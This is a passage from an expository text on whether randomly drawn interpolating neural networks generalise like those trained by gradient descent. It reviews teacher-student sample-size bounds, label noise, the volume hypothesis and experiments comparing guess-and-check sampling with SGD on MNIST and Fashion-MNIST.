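Making the surplus output weights small works better for shallow networks. Suppose that all weights and inputs in the example with 100 units lie between −1 and 1, and that τ is 0.1. The student's output is always within 0.1 of the teacher's if the student matches the teacher's 511 parameters to within 0.00005 and its other 95 output weights are within 0.000005 of zero. The probability of such a draw is at least e^(−6,600). By the ratio argument, about 66,000 examples are enough for an error of 10%, twice as many as with 8-bit weights.

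Deep linear networks, which have no activation function, are a simpler case. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) gives an upper limit on the number of examples that random interpolators need to generalise when the teacher is also a deep linear network. The experiments used guess and check to draw 1,000 networks with training loss below 0.01 for each of three models, and the test losses were consistent with the limit.

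### Wrong labels and missing teachers

The lemma assumes that the teacher is right about every label. Madhow and Wang also allow m wrong ones, which an adversary may choose after seeing the inputs. The error, measured against the true function, is then at most of order

k·(k*·L + m)·L*/N.

The proof fits the m wrong labels by adding about 4m/L units per layer to the teacher. Each added unit restricts about k weights, so the added units across all L layers restrict on the order of k·m weights. The student needs enough spare width to hold these units. If a constant share of the labels is wrong, this gives the tempered rate from the section on noisy labels.

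The learner can instead accept some training errors. Buzaglo and colleagues show that if the best available teacher makes some errors, a student allowed a slightly larger training error comes close to the teacher's test error. The required sample size then grows like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. In the example with 100 units, staying within 10 percentage points of the teacher's error takes about 674,000 examples instead of 34,000.

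Nobody knows how small a teacher can be for real data, so Buzaglo and colleagues calculate how small it would have to be for their bound to match the test error of a trained network. For ResNet18, a convolutional network with an error of about 30% on ImageNet, the teacher could have an eighth of the channels in each layer and about 241,000 parameters, with 2-bit weights. They cannot check whether such a teacher exists, because training may not find it even if it does.

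Assuming a narrow teacher is a strong restriction for shallow networks. A teacher with 5 hidden units and 100 inputs depends on only 5 weighted sums of the input, so it cannot separate the ball from the surrounding shell in Yu and colleagues' example. Buzaglo and colleagues reply that many real data sets vary mainly in a few directions, and that convolutional networks avoid the problem because images have only three colour channels.

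Even when a small teacher exists, the bound can be far above the actual error. For a single threshold neuron with 100 inputs, 8-bit weights and 10,000 examples, the lemma gives a bound of about 5.7%, while the Gibbs learner with real weights has an error of about 0.6% on Gaussian inputs.

The learner is also impossible to run at any useful scale, because the expected number of guesses can be as large as 1/p*, about 10^1,459 in the example. The theory matters in practice only if trained networks resemble random interpolators.

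### Does gradient descent choose like a random draw?

In the example with 100 units and 8-bit weights, after 100,000 training examples, interpolators with an error above 10% make up on average less than 10^−2,880 of all interpolators. Buzaglo and colleagues note that a training algorithm that generalises badly must strongly favour this tiny set. But gradient descent does not draw networks at random, so it could favour any tiny set, including one whose networks generalise much better than average.

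The volume hypothesis is that networks generalise because, among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well take up most of the volume, and that the training algorithm matters much less. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested it with guess and check and other methods that use no gradients. With few training examples, these methods reached about the same test accuracy as SGD.

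Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, estimated how often SGD ends at a given function that fits the training data, and how likely a random interpolator is to compute the same function. For several standard networks and data sets, the two probabilities correlated well, and a tiny fraction of the functions accounted for most of the probability in both cases. They concluded that SGD is not the main source of the networks' preference for simple functions. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the approximation behind this comparison requires infinitely wide networks.

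Peleg and Hein also dispute the result of Chiang and colleagues. They trained 2,000 small convolutional networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When they drew the initial weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, SGD reached a test accuracy of 83.6% and guess and check reached 82.8%. With standard, smaller initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Large initial weights make the outputs large, so the loss is already low when the network first fits the data. Training then almost stops, leaving a small margin. The scale of the weights does not affect guess and check, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not change its predictions. SGD also improved almost every random interpolator that Peleg and Hein used as a starting point.

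They then varied the width. SGD generalised better in wider networks, while random interpolators generalised about the same, although the sample size in the bound of Buzaglo and colleagues increases with width. The probability that a random draw fits the data also stayed about the same. Adding depth made random interpolators generalise worse, and SGD either got worse too or did not improve.

These experiments used at most 32 training examples, because the time guessing takes grows exponentially with the number of examples. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reached 600 examples with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which estimates how many weight settings have a given combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm moves randomly between weight settings, and the more common a combination is, the less likely the algorithm is to move to it, so it also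 spends time at rare ones. The networks had weights of +1 or −1, and the largest runs took more than three weeks. The table shows the results for the smallest network, which has about 76,000 weights, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), with ten classes each. For random interpolators, it gives the most common test accuracy.

| Training images | Digits: random | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: random | Clothing: gradient descent |
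|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap in accuracy shrinks as the training set grows, as it does in most of their other comparisons. Pakman and colleagues see this as a way to reconcile Peleg and Hein with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which found that on larger training sets, typical networks with low training loss generalise about as well as those from SGD, or better.

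The convergence is less clear in the error rates. On the clothing images, the error of random interpolators fell from 1.7 times that of gradient descent at 30 images to 1.4 times at 600. On the digits, it rose from 1.7 to 2.2 times. At 600 images, gradient descent was still 5 to 14 percentage points more accurate for all three networks and both data sets.

There is also theoretical evidence that the training algorithm matters. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) compare guess and check with gradient descent from small random weights in matrix factorisation. This is a simplified model of a network in which a product of weight matrices has to reproduce measurements of an unknown matrix. Madhow and Wang cite this work as showing that gradient methods can do better than random sampling.
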